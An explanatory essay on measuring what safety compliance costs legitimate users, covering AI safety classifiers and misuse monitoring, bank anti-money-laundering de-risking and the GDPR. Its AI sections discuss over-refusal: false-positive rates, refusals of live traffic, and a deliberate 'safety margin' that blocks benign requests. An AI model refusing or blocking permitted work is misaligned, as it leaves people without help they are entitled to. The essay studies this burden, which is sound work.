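# Measuring the burden that AI safety compliance places on legitimate users

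## What counts as a burden and how it can be measured

AI safety compliance means meeting rules and safeguards that aim to keep AI systems from causing harm. Governments impose some of these, such as a duty to report serious incidents or a licence requirement for exporting chips. AI companies add their own by screening requests, checking identities and withholding certain models from the public. Many of those affected are legitimate users, meaning people or firms whose purpose the measure does not target. The burden on them is everything they lose compared with what would have happened without the measure.

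Suppose an engineer at a small hospital asks an AI model how a published attack on an old server works, because she wants to patch the hospital's own server before the weekend. A classifier (a separate automated system that screens requests or answers and can block them) flags the request. She has paid for a service that did not help, and she spends an hour rewording the question. If the provider uses a fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, she gets an answer, but it may be worse, and she can't easily tell how much worse. More flags may put her account under review. If she gives up and leaves the server unpatched, some of the harm may fall on the hospital's patients, who never used the model.

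Logs capture little of the burden that a blocked request places on a legitimate user. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in a billing guide that when a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the reply carries the stop reason "refusal" and a category that identifies the classifier. An application can also have the system retry the request on an older model, and the answer then includes a note of the switch. A log can therefore record the block, its category and the retry, but not effects such as an hour of lost work or a server left unpatched.

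### Five kinds of burden

The engineer's losses are only some of the burdens that users can face. Sorting these burdens into five kinds is useful because most methods measure only one or two of them.

Direct compliance spending is the money and staff time spent meeting a requirement, for example on legal advice, audits or identity checks. It is the easiest kind of burden to count because it shows up in invoices and salaries. Delay is harder to count. A researcher who waits six weeks for permission to use a model pays nothing for the wait but may miss a grant deadline.

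Denial means that a legitimate user asks for something and is refused. A false positive (a legitimate request, customer or transaction that a safety measure flags or blocks) counts as denial when it ends in a block. So does de-risking, in which a bank drops whole groups of customers because checking them costs more than they bring in. Deterrence happens earlier, when people never ask or firms never enter a market because they expect a refusal, dislike the checks or do not know they would qualify.

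Changes in market structure affect even people who never encounter the rule. A compliance cost of $200,000 is 10% of revenue for a firm with sales of $2 million, but only 0.02% for a firm with sales of $1 billion. If the smaller firm closes, its customers have one fewer supplier and may pay more.

Adding the five together takes some care. When a firm raises prices to cover its audit bill, it shifts the cost to customers, so an analyst who counts both the bill and the price rise counts the same dollars twice.

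### What the user goes through

Public administration has a theory of burdens based on the experience of the person subject to a rule. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides that experience into learning costs, compliance costs and psychological costs. Learning costs arise when people search for information about a service and work out whether it applies to them. Compliance costs are the effort of following the rules, such as completing forms and documenting one's status. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and a sense of lost autonomy. The hospital engineer would face all three if her provider offered verified access, a programme that relaxes safeguards for users who prove who they are and what they do. She would have to find out about the programme, send proof of her job, and put up with being treated as a suspect until someone approved her. Moynihan and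 colleagues describe a similar feeling among benefit claimants, who must supply personal evidence that the state otherwise demands of people it suspects of breaking the law.

The theory began with welfare offices, but it also applies to demands made by private companies. Martin, Delaney and Doyle group switching insurers and returning goods with welfare applications as processes that take time and emotional effort. An AI company's identity check fits the same description.

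Moynihan and colleagues also distinguish administrative burden from red tape. Researchers usually reserve "red tape" for rules with no legitimate purpose, whereas an administrative burden often serves one. A large measured burden therefore doesn't prove that a safeguard is a mistake, but it does raise the question of who should carry it. In a later book, *Administrative Burden* (2018), Herd and Moynihan argue that the least advantaged people tend to face more burdens and have fewer resources to overcome them. They also argue that a government can often take on the work itself, for instance by having officials look up a person's citizenship in a database instead of asking for papers.

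Herd and Moynihan's figures give some idea of how many people burdens can deter. Nearly everyone eligible for Social Security or Medicare in the United States receives it. The share is far lower for programmes that test income and so have to ask many more questions, at about 65% for food stamps and 50% to 70% for Medicaid. About half of the immigrants who could become US citizens never apply. Some of them may not want to, as Herd and Moynihan say, so the gap between eligible people and applicants is better treated as an upper limit on deterrence than as an estimate of it.

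### The missing comparison

The definition of burden contains a comparison with a world that nobody gets to see. Statisticians write the problem down with two "potential outcomes" for each user. Let Y(0) be what the user would achieve without the measure, in income or finished projects, say, and Y(1) what the same user achieves with it. Then

burden on user *i* = Yᵢ(0) − Yᵢ(1)

For any one user, the data contain the outcome with the rule or the outcome without it, but not both. Every method for measuring burdens therefore uses some substitute for the missing number, and the obvious substitutes are poor. Comparing a firm before and after a rule attributes to the rule the effects of whatever else happened that year, including a recession. Comparing firms under the rule with firms outside it has a similar problem, because any differences that existed beforehand are counted as effects of the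 rule.

Deterred users make the problem worse because they leave no record. In a hypothetical example, a service receives 10,000 requests a week, all of them innocent. Biologists send 1,000, and the classifier blocks 20% of those. Everybody else sends 9,000, and it blocks 0.1% of those. The service therefore blocks 209 requests, or 2.1%. If half of the biologists then give up and leave, it blocks 109 of the remaining 9,500 requests, or 1.1%. The logged block rate has almost halved because the safeguard drove away half of the group it blocked most often.

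An organisation that can vary its own procedure can run a randomised trial to measure how many people the procedure keeps out. Ericson, Layton and colleagues ran one with the marketplace where people in Massachusetts buy subsidised health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. A simplified form on which people only had to tick a box raised enrolment by 11%, compared with 7.9% for a personalised reminder letter and 4.5% for a generic one. The extra people who enrolled with the tick-box form are those the ordinary procedure had kept out, so the trial counts them without having to identify them. Ericson and colleagues also estimated that getting the same increase by cutting premiums would take about $6 million in subsidies. An AI company could test two versions of a verification form in the same way.

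The harm from deterrence depends on how much each deterred user loses, as well as how many are deterred. Some economists treat a hurdle as a filter that mostly turns away the people who want the thing least, in which case the average deterred user loses less than the average remaining user would. The welfare research gives reason to doubt this, because the people who drop out of welfare programs are often those with the greatest need and the least time or help. For AI safeguards, the answer probably depends on whether the people who leave are casual users or specialists.

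### Methods from older fields of regulation

Governments most often reach for the Standard Cost Model, which prices paperwork. Torriti sets out its variables. The price of one filing is an hourly wage, with overheads, multiplied by the hours it takes. The quantity is the number of businesses affected multiplied by how often each must file:

cost per year = wage × hours × businesses × filings per business

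If 1,000 firms each spend two hours on a form four times a year, at €50 an hour, the form costs €400,000 a year. The model is easy to run and its results are easy to compare across laws, but its inputs are rough. Torriti describes how wages normally come from official statistics and the cost of outside advisers from a national average, so the estimate misses the higher cost to a start-up that hires an expensive lawyer. The model also measures only compliance spending, so when a rule drives a firm out of business, the measured cost falls because fewer firms are left to comply. There are many alternatives, and *A review and evaluation of methodologies to calculate tax compliance costs*, by Ramboll Management Consulting, The Evaluation Partnership and Europe Economic Research, compares twelve methods for tax alone.

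Surveys can capture burdens that don't appear on invoices, including stress, confusion and the decision not to apply, but the results depend heavily on who is asked. *The Experience of Administrative Burdens in SNAP and Medicaid* (Roll, Despard and Chun, 2025) used a nationally representative sample of low-wage workers, which can include people who never claimed food stamps or Medicaid. A survey of current recipients would miss them. Survey answers can also be unreliable, because people misremember how long a form took, and a firm that hopes to weaken a rule has a reason to exaggerate its cost.

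Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group hit by a rule with the change in a similar group that was outside it. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace the method to the 1840s and call it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. In its basic form it needs two groups and two periods:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

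Suppose firms covered by a new law launched 100 products in the year before it and 80 in the year after, while firms outside the law went from 100 to 95. The difference-in-differences estimate is −20 − (−5) = −15, or 15 launches lost. Because the outcome is a total for the whole market, it can reflect the missing products of firms that never started, so this is one of the few methods that can detect deterrence.

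The calculation is valid only if, without the law, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. Baker and colleagues call this the parallel trends assumption, and no data can prove it, because nobody can observe how the regulated group would have changed without the law. The calculation also assumes that firms don't react before the start date, but many begin to prepare on the day a law passes. Finally, it assumes that the law doesn't affect the comparison group. This is false whenever customers leave a regulated firm for an unregulated one, and the second firm's gain then makes the law's effect on the first look bigger than it is. The regressions that researchers used for years can even produce an effect with the wrong sign when a rule starts at different times in different places.

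An event study estimates how much an announcement changed a company's value. The researcher estimates how the share price would have moved with the market that day, subtracts that from the actual movement, and multiplies the difference by the company's value. If shares in a company worth $10 billion fall 3%, and the market's decline explains one percentage point of that, the estimated loss from the news is about $200 million. The method is fast, and it includes losses that investors expect years ahead. But it works only for listed companies and only for news that surprised investors. It also measures only the loss to shareholders, and a rule that shuts out a company's competitors may raise its share price while its customers pay more.

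Structural demand models try to measure what customers lose when a product disappears or gets worse. The researcher uses past choices to estimate how much people value each option and how strongly price puts them off, then computes their welfare with and without the product. In the widely used logit model, with V for the appeal of each option and α for the weight people give to a dollar of price, the change for an average user is

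change in welfare = (1/α) × [ln Σ exp(V) after − ln Σ exp(V) before]

If a rule removes one of a user's three equally good options, the bracket equals ln(2/3), or about −0.41. With α at 0.1, the user is about $4 worse off each time he chooses. No other method here values a product that is no longer available, but the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about which products people regard as close substitutes. The method is weakest for products that have never been on sale.

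Audit studies send matched applicants, alike in everything except one trait, through the same approval process. If a provider approves 80% of applications from researchers at well-known universities and 65% of otherwise identical ones from independent researchers, the 15-point gap is the effect of affiliation. This method gives unusually clean evidence about denial and delay but doesn't cover people who never applied. It also becomes impractical, and possibly illegal, when applicants must submit genuine identity documents.

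### Test sets and production logs

A common way to measure the burden of AI safeguards is to send a model a test set of harmless requests and count the refusals. This gives a false positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that the safeguard flags or blocks. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside probe, did this with multiple-choice academic questions, using Claude Opus 4.8 as a control. It warns that, as with all such tests, the rate describes the classifier only at the time of testing, because the company can retune the classifier on its servers without changing the model.

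The choice of test questions matters at least as much. Plainly innocent questions understate the burden on people who work near dangerous subjects, while a set made up entirely of borderline questions overstates the burden on ordinary users. A small set can also miss false positives. In preliminary tests on synthetic data, Anthropic found that a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons caught 94.8% of harmful queries with no false positives. When a test finds no false positives, a rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence, at 3 divided by the number of harmless items. If a test used 300 harmless items, the true rate could still be 1%, or 10,000 wrong flags in a million legitimate conversations.

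Production logs avoid the problem of invented questions because they record what real users sent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on preventing users from tricking models past their safeguards, reports that an earlier system refused 0.38% of live traffic. The figure includes both correct and mistaken refusals, since a log does not record what the sender intended. Even at that rate, someone who sent 100 requests would have a 32% chance of at least one refusal if refusals fell at random. In practice, they probably fall mostly on people in a few fields, such as security and biology, while most users never see any.

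Logs can also be missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human-feedback contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Whether a false positive rate of 1% is low depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for a worked example. In self-assessment, a technique Anthropic uses, the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, and the model produces a brief verdict on the conversation, with the type of harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On Claude Fable 5, at a false positive rate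 of 1%, self-assessment catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as possibly harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

Zhang and colleagues give no base rate with these figures, so this example uses a hypothetical one of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a million conversations would divide as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 78 | 22 | 100 |
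| Legitimate | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All | 10,077 | 989,923 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,077 flags, 78 are right, which is 0.8%. The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall (the share of all harmful cases that the measure catches) and *f* for the false positive rate, is

share of flags that are right = *rb* / [*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)]

Better recall would barely increase the share of flags that are right. Even if self-assessment caught all 100 harmful conversations, that share would still be only 1%. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008%, or one legitimate conversation in 12,800. A higher base rate would have a similar effect. If 1 conversation in 100 were harmful, 44% of flags would be right with the original recall and false positive rate.

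The 9,999 flags come after the model has replied and feed monitoring and human review, so most of the senders would notice nothing unless a reviewer acted. The calculation also treats the stronger classifier's labels as correct. If both systems wrongly flag the same harmless conversation, that counts as a success, and if self-assessment catches real misuse that the stronger classifier missed, that counts as a false positive. The 1% is therefore the share of conversations not flagged by the stronger classifier that self-assessment did flag.

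How much a flag burdens a user depends on what the company does next. Anthropic has described a two-stage design in which a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and, instead of refusing what it flags, passes it to a more accurate classifier. If the second stage cleared 95% of the 9,999 legitimate conversations in the example, about 500 users would still be blocked. Some of those blocks would be deliberate, because Anthropic sets its classifiers with a "safety margin", a band of benign and low-risk requests that it blocks to be surer of catching harmful ones. It made that margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

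## Anti-money-laundering rules and bank customers

Banks have screened their customers for signs of crime for more than half a century, so the dispute over how screening burdens legitimate users is much older in banking than in AI. Money laundering means passing off criminal proceeds as honest income. US rules against it go back to the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. *Anti-Money Laundering*, by Judge and Kashyap, describes how Congress widened them during the war on drugs and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when tracing money on its way to terrorists became a second aim. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body created in 1989, sets standards and assesses how well each country meets them.

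### From identity check to fine

When a customer asks for an account, bank staff verify the person's name, address, date of birth and tax number. For a company, they also identify its owners. They ask what the account is for and use the answers to give it a risk rating, which determines how closely the bank will watch it. Employees or software then look for transactions that are unusual for the customer. An investigator reviews each alert, and if the activity still looks wrong, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury. Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, suspicious or not. Congress has never changed that threshold, so inflation has pushed more ordinary transactions above it.

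Very few alerts end in a report. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied 11 banks and credit unions for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). One community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine reports, or about one for every 780 alerts. Such a ratio is unsurprising when money laundering is rare. The bank spent about $4,100 per report, or roughly $5 per alert. Most of the customers whose activity triggered alerts probably never noticed.

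Banks must keep suspicious activity reports confidential. If a bank closes an account because of one, the customer may therefore never learn the reason or get a chance to correct a mistake.

Regulators examine US banks every 12 to 18 months. In fiscal years 2015 to 2018 they cited about 23% of banks each year for violations, most of them technical, and took formal enforcement action after fewer than 1% of examinations. Banks still have to plan for very large penalties, even though they are very unlikely. The federal government assessed about $5.2 billion for violations between January 2009 and December 2015, and HSBC agreed in 2012 to pay $1.9 billion over money laundering and sanctions failures.

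### When an account costs more than it earns

A small expected-value model shows how this leads to de-risking. Let *m* be what an account earns the bank in a year after ordinary running costs, *k* the yearly cost of extra checks on the customer, and *L* the bank's loss if a regulator penalises it over the account. The chance of a penalty in a given year is *p*₀ without the extra checks and a smaller number, *p*₁, with them. The bank's yearly profit is then

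- *m* − *p*₀*L* if it keeps the account without extra checks
- *m* − *k* − *p*₁*L* if it keeps the account and does the checks
- 0 if it closes the account.

Suppose two shops that send money abroad for migrant workers use the same bank. The small one earns the bank $1,200 a year and the large one $5,000. Extra checks on either shop cost $1,500 and cut the chance of a penalty from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000. These numbers are invented.

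| Bank's yearly profit | Small shop | Large shop |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of $1 million, no extra checks | $700 | $4,500 |
| Penalty of $1 million, extra checks | −$350 | $3,450 |
| Penalty of $4 million, no extra checks | −$800 | $3,000 |
| Penalty of $4 million, extra checks | −$500 | $3,300 |

With a penalty of $1 million, the bank keeps both shops as customers and skips the checks. When the penalty rises to $4 million, it starts checking the large shop, presumably as the regulator wanted, but closes the small shop's account, even though that shop is as honest as before. Checking the small shop would cost $300 more than its account earns, so the bank would lose money even if the checks proved the shop's innocence beyond doubt.

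In *Debanked*, Whyte (2024) reaches the same conclusion with a similar calculation. He wrote the paper for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank that argues for free markets and lighter regulation. His list of customers likely to lose their accounts includes charities, bookmakers at racecourses, sex workers and small companies that trade with developing countries. He argues that most of them are innocent, but that a bank would spend more identifying the innocent ones than their business is worth.

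The bank's calculation leaves out the shop's own loss. If closure costs the small shop $20,000 a year, a $600 fee to cover the bank's checks on it would leave both sides better off. One credit union in GAO's study did something like this, charging businesses such as money transmitters and cheque cashers a monthly fee towards site visits and monitoring. The other ten institutions charged no such fee, and at least six of the 11 refused accounts to these businesses altogether. Fear of ruinous penalties may partly explain this. A banker near the Mexican border told GAO that his bank stayed out of one border town because penalties there could be high enough to shut down the whole bank. A bank that thinks this way will turn down customers even when the expected profit from serving them is positive.

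### What banks spend on compliance

The 11 institutions that GAO studied each spent between about $14,000 and $21 million on direct compliance costs in 2018. This was about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest and 0.6% at the three largest. Size explains only part of the difference. ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Estimates Bank Costs for AML/BSA Compliance* (2020) gives the full range as 0.4% to 2.4%, with community banks at both ends. GAO chose a varied group of institutions and warned against generalising from them.

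GAO estimated costs from staff time, software and outside contractors, and excluded fines, office space and the depreciation of computer systems. At one very large bank, this method gave a total of about $15 million, more than the compliance department's entire budget of about $13 million. That budget included travel and office space, but not the hours that tellers and branch managers spent on compliance.

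The figures cited in political debate are far larger. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products to banks, estimated the worldwide cost of financial crime compliance at $274 billion in 2022, up from $214 billion in 2020. For the United Kingdom, it and the consultancy Oxford Economics estimated £34.5 billion a year. Whyte divides this among roughly 160 million customers of UK banks to get about £220 each, and notes that the total is double what the government spends on policing all other crimes.

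These totals and GAO's percentages can both be right, because they cover different work at different firms and use different denominators. GAO covered the requirements of one body of US law at banks and credit unions and left out sanctions screening. A LexisNexis survey of 152 US institutions in 2018 included sanctions screening and also covered insurers and investment firms. LexisNexis expressed costs as a share of total assets, while GAO mainly used a share of operating expenses. At one of GAO's very large banks, the same costs were 0.02% of assets and 0.7% of operating expenses.

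Scaling a survey up to a whole country can add a much larger error. Suppose nine of the ten banks in a survey spend $1 million each and the tenth spends $91 million. The average is $10 million, and multiplying it by the country's 1,000 banks gives $10 billion. But if only ten of the 1,000 banks spend $91 million and the rest spend $1 million, the true total is $1.9 billion. Careful researchers correct for this by weighting banks by size, but the result then depends on the weights and on the answers of a few very large firms.

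Cost figures for individual banks can agree quite well when the banks are similar. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, found a median of $24.8 million among US banks with assets of $50 billion to $200 billion. The two largest banks in GAO's study, both with more than $50 billion in assets, spent about $15 million and $21 million. GAO also reviewed seven earlier cost studies, including the Bank Policy Institute's and the LexisNexis survey, and concluded that their results could not be compared because they covered different institutions and counted different things as costs.

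None of these figures measures the burden on customers. They include what a bank would spend on identity checks anyway to protect itself from fraud, and they leave out everything that customers lose. Turning people away even lowers the figures. All but the largest of GAO's 11 institutions said they kept compliance costs down by avoiding certain products, places or customers. One small bank decided against opening a branch near a college campus because monitoring the accounts of so many international students would have been costly and risky.

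### Account closures in the United Kingdom

Whyte, citing a newspaper report, writes that UK banks closed 343,000 accounts in 2021/22, up from 45,000 in 2017. In about half of the cases, he writes, the bank could not satisfy itself that the customer was not involved in financial crime. He blames stricter money-laundering regulations introduced in 2017, but this is a before-and-after comparison, and the period included a pandemic.

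The "about half" figure is weaker still. Whyte attributes it to a review by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, of data from 34 banks and payment firms. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts* (2023) warns that gaps and inconsistencies in the data ruled out accurate totals or averages, so the FCA published only the range for the middle half of firms. From July 2022 to June 2023, these firms closed 0.2% to 3.4% of personal accounts and 1% to 6.9% of business accounts. They rejected 0.1% to 6.7% of personal applications and 0.2% to 11.4% of business applications.

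The most common reasons for refusals, suspensions and closures were financial crime concerns and dormancy, and closing an unused account burdens hardly anyone. Whyte's 343,000 closures are about 0.2% of his figure of 160 million customers, which is at the bottom of the FCA's range for personal accounts, so the two sources may be counting different things. It is also unclear how many closures affected legitimate users, because a bank that closes an account over unresolved doubts never finds out whether the customer was a criminal.

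Raw refusal rates for basic bank accounts can be badly misleading. The nine largest UK banks and building societies must offer these free accounts, which have no overdraft, to eligible people who can't get another account. In 2023, the FCA found that the middle half of providers rejected between 1% and 35.7% of applicants, and it suspected that some were rejecting far too many. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) attributes much of the gap to differences in record-keeping and the order of the application steps. Some banks ran their crime checks before moving a customer on to the basic account application, so they didn't count people who failed those checks as rejected applicants.

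The follow-up also found that, as the expected-value model predicts, some firms turned customers away because of a general concern about the group they belonged to, or because extra checks would cost too much. Forms and procedures caused other problems. Charities struggled to fit roles such as treasurer into application forms, people without a utility bill could not prove their address, and some firms assumed that customers with learning disabilities could not manage an account. Nobody could say how many people these problems affected. Many firms did not record which business sectors their rejected customers came from, and staff at several had filed large numbers of cases under "other".

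### Evidence from the US border with Mexico

For *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), GAO surveyed a nationally representative sample of 406 banks, including all 115 that operated near the border with Mexico. It estimated that 80% of the border banks had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons related to money-laundering risk. The weighted response rate was 46.5%, so the estimate would be too high if banks unhappy with the rules were more likely to reply.

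Closures like these can be what the law intends. Of the border banks that closed accounts, 93% closed some because they had filed suspicious activity reports on the customer. GAO uses "derisking" only for closures without credible evidence of wrongdoing, but these are hard to distinguish from other closures. Three of 19 border banks it interviewed automatically closed an account after filing a set number of reports on it, between one and four. Some bankers also admitted to filing reports to avoid criticism from examiners, without believing that anything was wrong. A bank that did both could close a legitimate customer's account because of a report it had filed only to protect itself.

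Banks also refused business before any suspicion arose. About three-quarters of the border banks limited or refused accounts for money services businesses, a legal category that includes money transmitters and currency exchanges. 80% of border banks cited heightened regulatory attention as a reason for restricting risky types of business. A later survey, summarised in GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019), found that 40 of the 86 responding banks that served money transmitters had closed at least one transmitter's account for reasons related to money laundering.

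The problem looks larger when measured by the number of banks closing accounts than by the number of accounts closed. Fifteen banks told GAO that they had closed 5,396 personal accounts at border branches in 2016 for these reasons, and one very large bank closed 4,402 of them. The two very large banks that made most of the closures nationwide closed fewer than 0.5% of their accounts. A closure can still do serious harm to the customer. The owner of a produce business in a border community needed almost seven months to open a new account, a process that involved bankers in several cities on both sides of the border. A money services business owner in San Ysidro, California, said that banks had closed his account three times in 35 years.

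Banks also closed whole branches. Calexico, California, lost five of its six between 2013 and 2016. GAO modeled branch closures nationwide and found that a county with 200 suspicious activity reports per billion dollars of deposits was about 8 percentage points more likely to lose a branch in the following year than a county with none. The most urban counties were 22 points more likely to lose one than the most rural, and younger and richer counties also lost more, perhaps because people there bank by phone. GAO says the model can't prove that the rules caused closures. A high number of reports could equally reflect heavy compliance work or a lot of crime. Six of the ten border banks that discussed their branch closures with GAO said compliance had played no part.

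### Did the rules cause the closures?

The fullest challenge to the usual account is *Heat versus Light*, a paper by Nance, Tsingou and Kay (2021) published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. They accept that banks have dropped whole groups of customers, but they doubt that money-laundering rules are the main reason or that the damage has been as widespread as critics predicted.

Much of the evidence concerns correspondent banking, in which a bank handles payments and accounts for a bank in another country. A bank on a small island may depend on one such relationship to send or receive dollars. The number of active correspondents worldwide fell by 22% between January 2011 and December 2019. Over the same period, the number of payment messages rose by about 45% and their total value by about 22%. Remittances, the money that migrants send home, also kept growing. The cost of sending $200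 fell from about 9.5% of the amount in 2009 to 7.2% at the end of 2017.

Nance and colleagues recognise that global totals can hide local losses. The value of payments fell in 78 of 228 jurisdictions. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the cost of sending money rose from 5.9% to 6.2% between 2018 and 2019. The effect of losing correspondents also varied. Vanuatu and Bermuda both lost more than half of theirs, but the value of payments rose by 65% in Vanuatu and fell by 24% in Bermuda.

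They make several arguments about the cause.

- **Timing.** Correspondent relationships were already declining in 2011, before the huge fines that critics blame. The International Monetary Fund traces the retreat to the 2008 financial crisis, after which banks had to hold more capital and became choosier about markets.
- **What banks and officials say.** In a World Bank survey, 95% of large international banks blamed concerns about money laundering and terrorist financing for the decline. Only 48% of banking authorities and 19% of local and regional banks agreed, and both of these groups more often pointed to low profits.
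- **The nature of the fines.** By the International Monetary Fund's calculation, money-laundering failures account for only 16% of what banks have paid for misconduct. The largest penalties mostly followed years of serious violations, often of sanctions, so an honest mistake over one customer was unlikely to bring a billion-dollar fine.
- **Where payments get stuck.** Two-thirds of US non-profits that work internationally reported banking problems in a 2016 survey. The destination they most often named for delayed transfers was Europe, ahead of places that banks would normally consider riskier.

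These arguments seriously weaken the claim that large fines alone caused de-risking, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that the rules contributed to it. For instance, the timing argument can't rule out an effect from the compliance duties that Congress added in 2001, because the correspondent data begin long after that.

The survey answers are also hard to interpret because anti-money-laundering rules can themselves make an account unprofitable. In the invented example, the small shop is unprofitable because its checks cost $1,500, so a bank that closed its account could truthfully cite either low profits or the rules. When GAO asked banks why they limited accounts for money transmitters, the most common answer was that rising compliance costs had made the accounts unprofitable.

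Banks may also act on a mistaken view of their legal risk. Border bankers told GAO that many banks in the region had stopped serving cross-border businesses after the HSBC case, even though HSBC's conduct was unusual. However, large banks have a reason to blame regulators for decisions that are unpopular with customers.

Growth in payments does not settle the question either, because payments might have grown faster without the closures, as Nance and colleagues acknowledge. Neither side has a good comparison group. A stronger study would follow accounts that earned banks similar amounts but carried different money-laundering risks, and check whether their closure rates diverged after a rule or its enforcement changed. It would need records of why each account was closed, which many UK firms failed to keep. On the present evidence, the rules probably explain some closures, especially of small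 accounts that need expensive checks, but nobody has shown what share.

### How governments have responded

The UK government responded in 2023 with plans to raise the minimum notice before a closure from 60 to 90 days and to make banks explain closures more fully. This would give customers more time to find another bank but would not change banks' reasons for closing accounts. The FCA pointed out that France gives residents a right to an account and that Belgium extends this right to businesses. In 2024 the FCA said that whether to create a similar right for larger charities and organisations was for the government and Parliament to decide.

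Whyte would prefer to scale the rules back. If they stay, he wants taxpayers to compensate banks for their compliance costs. In the invented example, the bank would then earn $1,000 a year on the small shop even with a $4 million penalty, so it would keep the shop as a customer. The cost would move to the public budget, where voters could see it, but banks would have less reason to keep their checks cheap.

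In the United States, GAO recommended in 2018 that the Treasury's enforcement network and the bank regulators review how their rules affect banks' willingness to serve customers, and the bank regulators agreed. In 2021 Congress passed a broad reform, the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. Judge and Kashyap credit Congress with trying to make the system more efficient but say it made little effort to rethink the design. By September 2023 the US Treasury had published a strategy on de-risking, and that month the FCA suggested that the UK government consider one of its own.

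### What the rules achieve

Investigators use the information that banks collect. In GAO's survey of six federal agencies, more than 72% of investigators, analysts and prosecutors had used banks' reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. The US tax authority's criminal investigators reported in 2023 that, over three years, more than 83% of the cases they recommended for prosecution had a main suspect who appeared in a related report.

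That figure does not show that the report changed the outcome. Financial firms filed 3.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2022, up from about 60,000 in 1996, and they filed even more reports of large cash transactions. Some suspects would appear in the database even if nobody had used it to find them. Most agencies don't track what a report contributed to a case, and officials told GAO that it is difficult to separate a report's effect from that of other evidence.

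Critics prefer to measure success by how much criminal money the authorities recover, and by that measure the results look very poor. Judge and Kashyap cite a United Nations estimate that the system captures 0.2% of illicit money flows. The highest figure they found is 1.1%, from Europol, the European Union's police agency. These percentages are rough because, although the amount seized is known, the total that criminals earn is partly guesswork.

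The recovery rate would be a poor guide to deterrence even if it were exact. Suppose criminals launder $100 billion a year under weak rules and the authorities recover $1 billion. Stricter rules then deter some crime, so criminals launder only $40 billion and the authorities recover $400 million. The recovery rate is still 1% and the amount recovered has fallen by 60%, even though the rules have prevented $60 billion of laundering. Low seizures could therefore mean that the system fails to catch criminals or that it deters them. The leaks and tax amnesties that Judge and Kashyap describe suggest that a good deal of illicit money still goes undetected. After the United States offered reduced penalties in 2009, more than 100,000 taxpayers disclosed secret offshore accounts and paid over $11 billion.

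Whyte says there is no evidence that the rules reduce crime, whereas Judge and Kashyap have no doubt that they do some good. They disagree partly because they compare the rules with different alternatives. Judge and Kashyap compare them with having no such rules, which would deprive investigators of a source they use constantly. Whyte mainly proposes returning to the UK rules from before 2017. So bank reports could be indispensable to investigators even if the 2017 additions achieved very little.

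Industry groups have asked the US government to double the dollar thresholds for reports. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network calculated that doubling them would have cut cash reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018. At the 11 institutions GAO studied, cash reports accounted for about 3% of direct compliance costs on average and suspicious activity reports for about 25%. If costs fell in line with the number of reports, the change would save roughly 7% of direct compliance costs. The saving could well be smaller, because most of the money goes on monitoring and investigating alerts, much of which banks would still have to do. Law enforcement agencies told GAO that they feared losing useful leads. Comparing that loss with the saving would require knowing how many cases depended on reports of amounts between the old and new thresholds, and most agencies do not collect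 that information.

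## The GDPR and the firms that had to comply with it

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is easier to study than bank screening, which developed over decades and left researchers no clear baseline for comparison. The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. Dozens of countries have since passed their own privacy laws, and Johnson (2024), in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, credits the GDPR with setting much of the agenda.

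Under the GDPR, a firm needs a legal basis to handle personal data about people in the EU, which for many consumer services means asking for consent. People can see the data a firm holds on them, correct it, delete it or take it elsewhere. The firm must collect no more than it needs, keep records of what it does with the data and report breaches. Some firms must also appoint a data protection officer. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. The law also covers firms outside the EU that serve people inside it.

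Enforcement of the GDPR began on the same day across the EU, so researchers can compare data from before and after that date and avoid the errors that staggered start dates can cause. But firms had two years' warning, and many had spent money or changed their plans before enforcement began. The law also applies to firms outside the EU that serve European users, so it is hard to find similar firms that were unaffected.

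### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in the Play Store, Google's shop for Android apps, every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The store held 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a third of them by the end of 2018. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but about 600,000 did in the second quarter of 2018. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2% after the GDPR took effect.

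The researchers found new apps through Google's suggestions of similar apps, and they spotted only 44% in the quarter of their launch. The last few quarters would therefore have shown a drop in new apps even without the GDPR. To correct for this, the researchers compared only apps they had found equally soon after launch.

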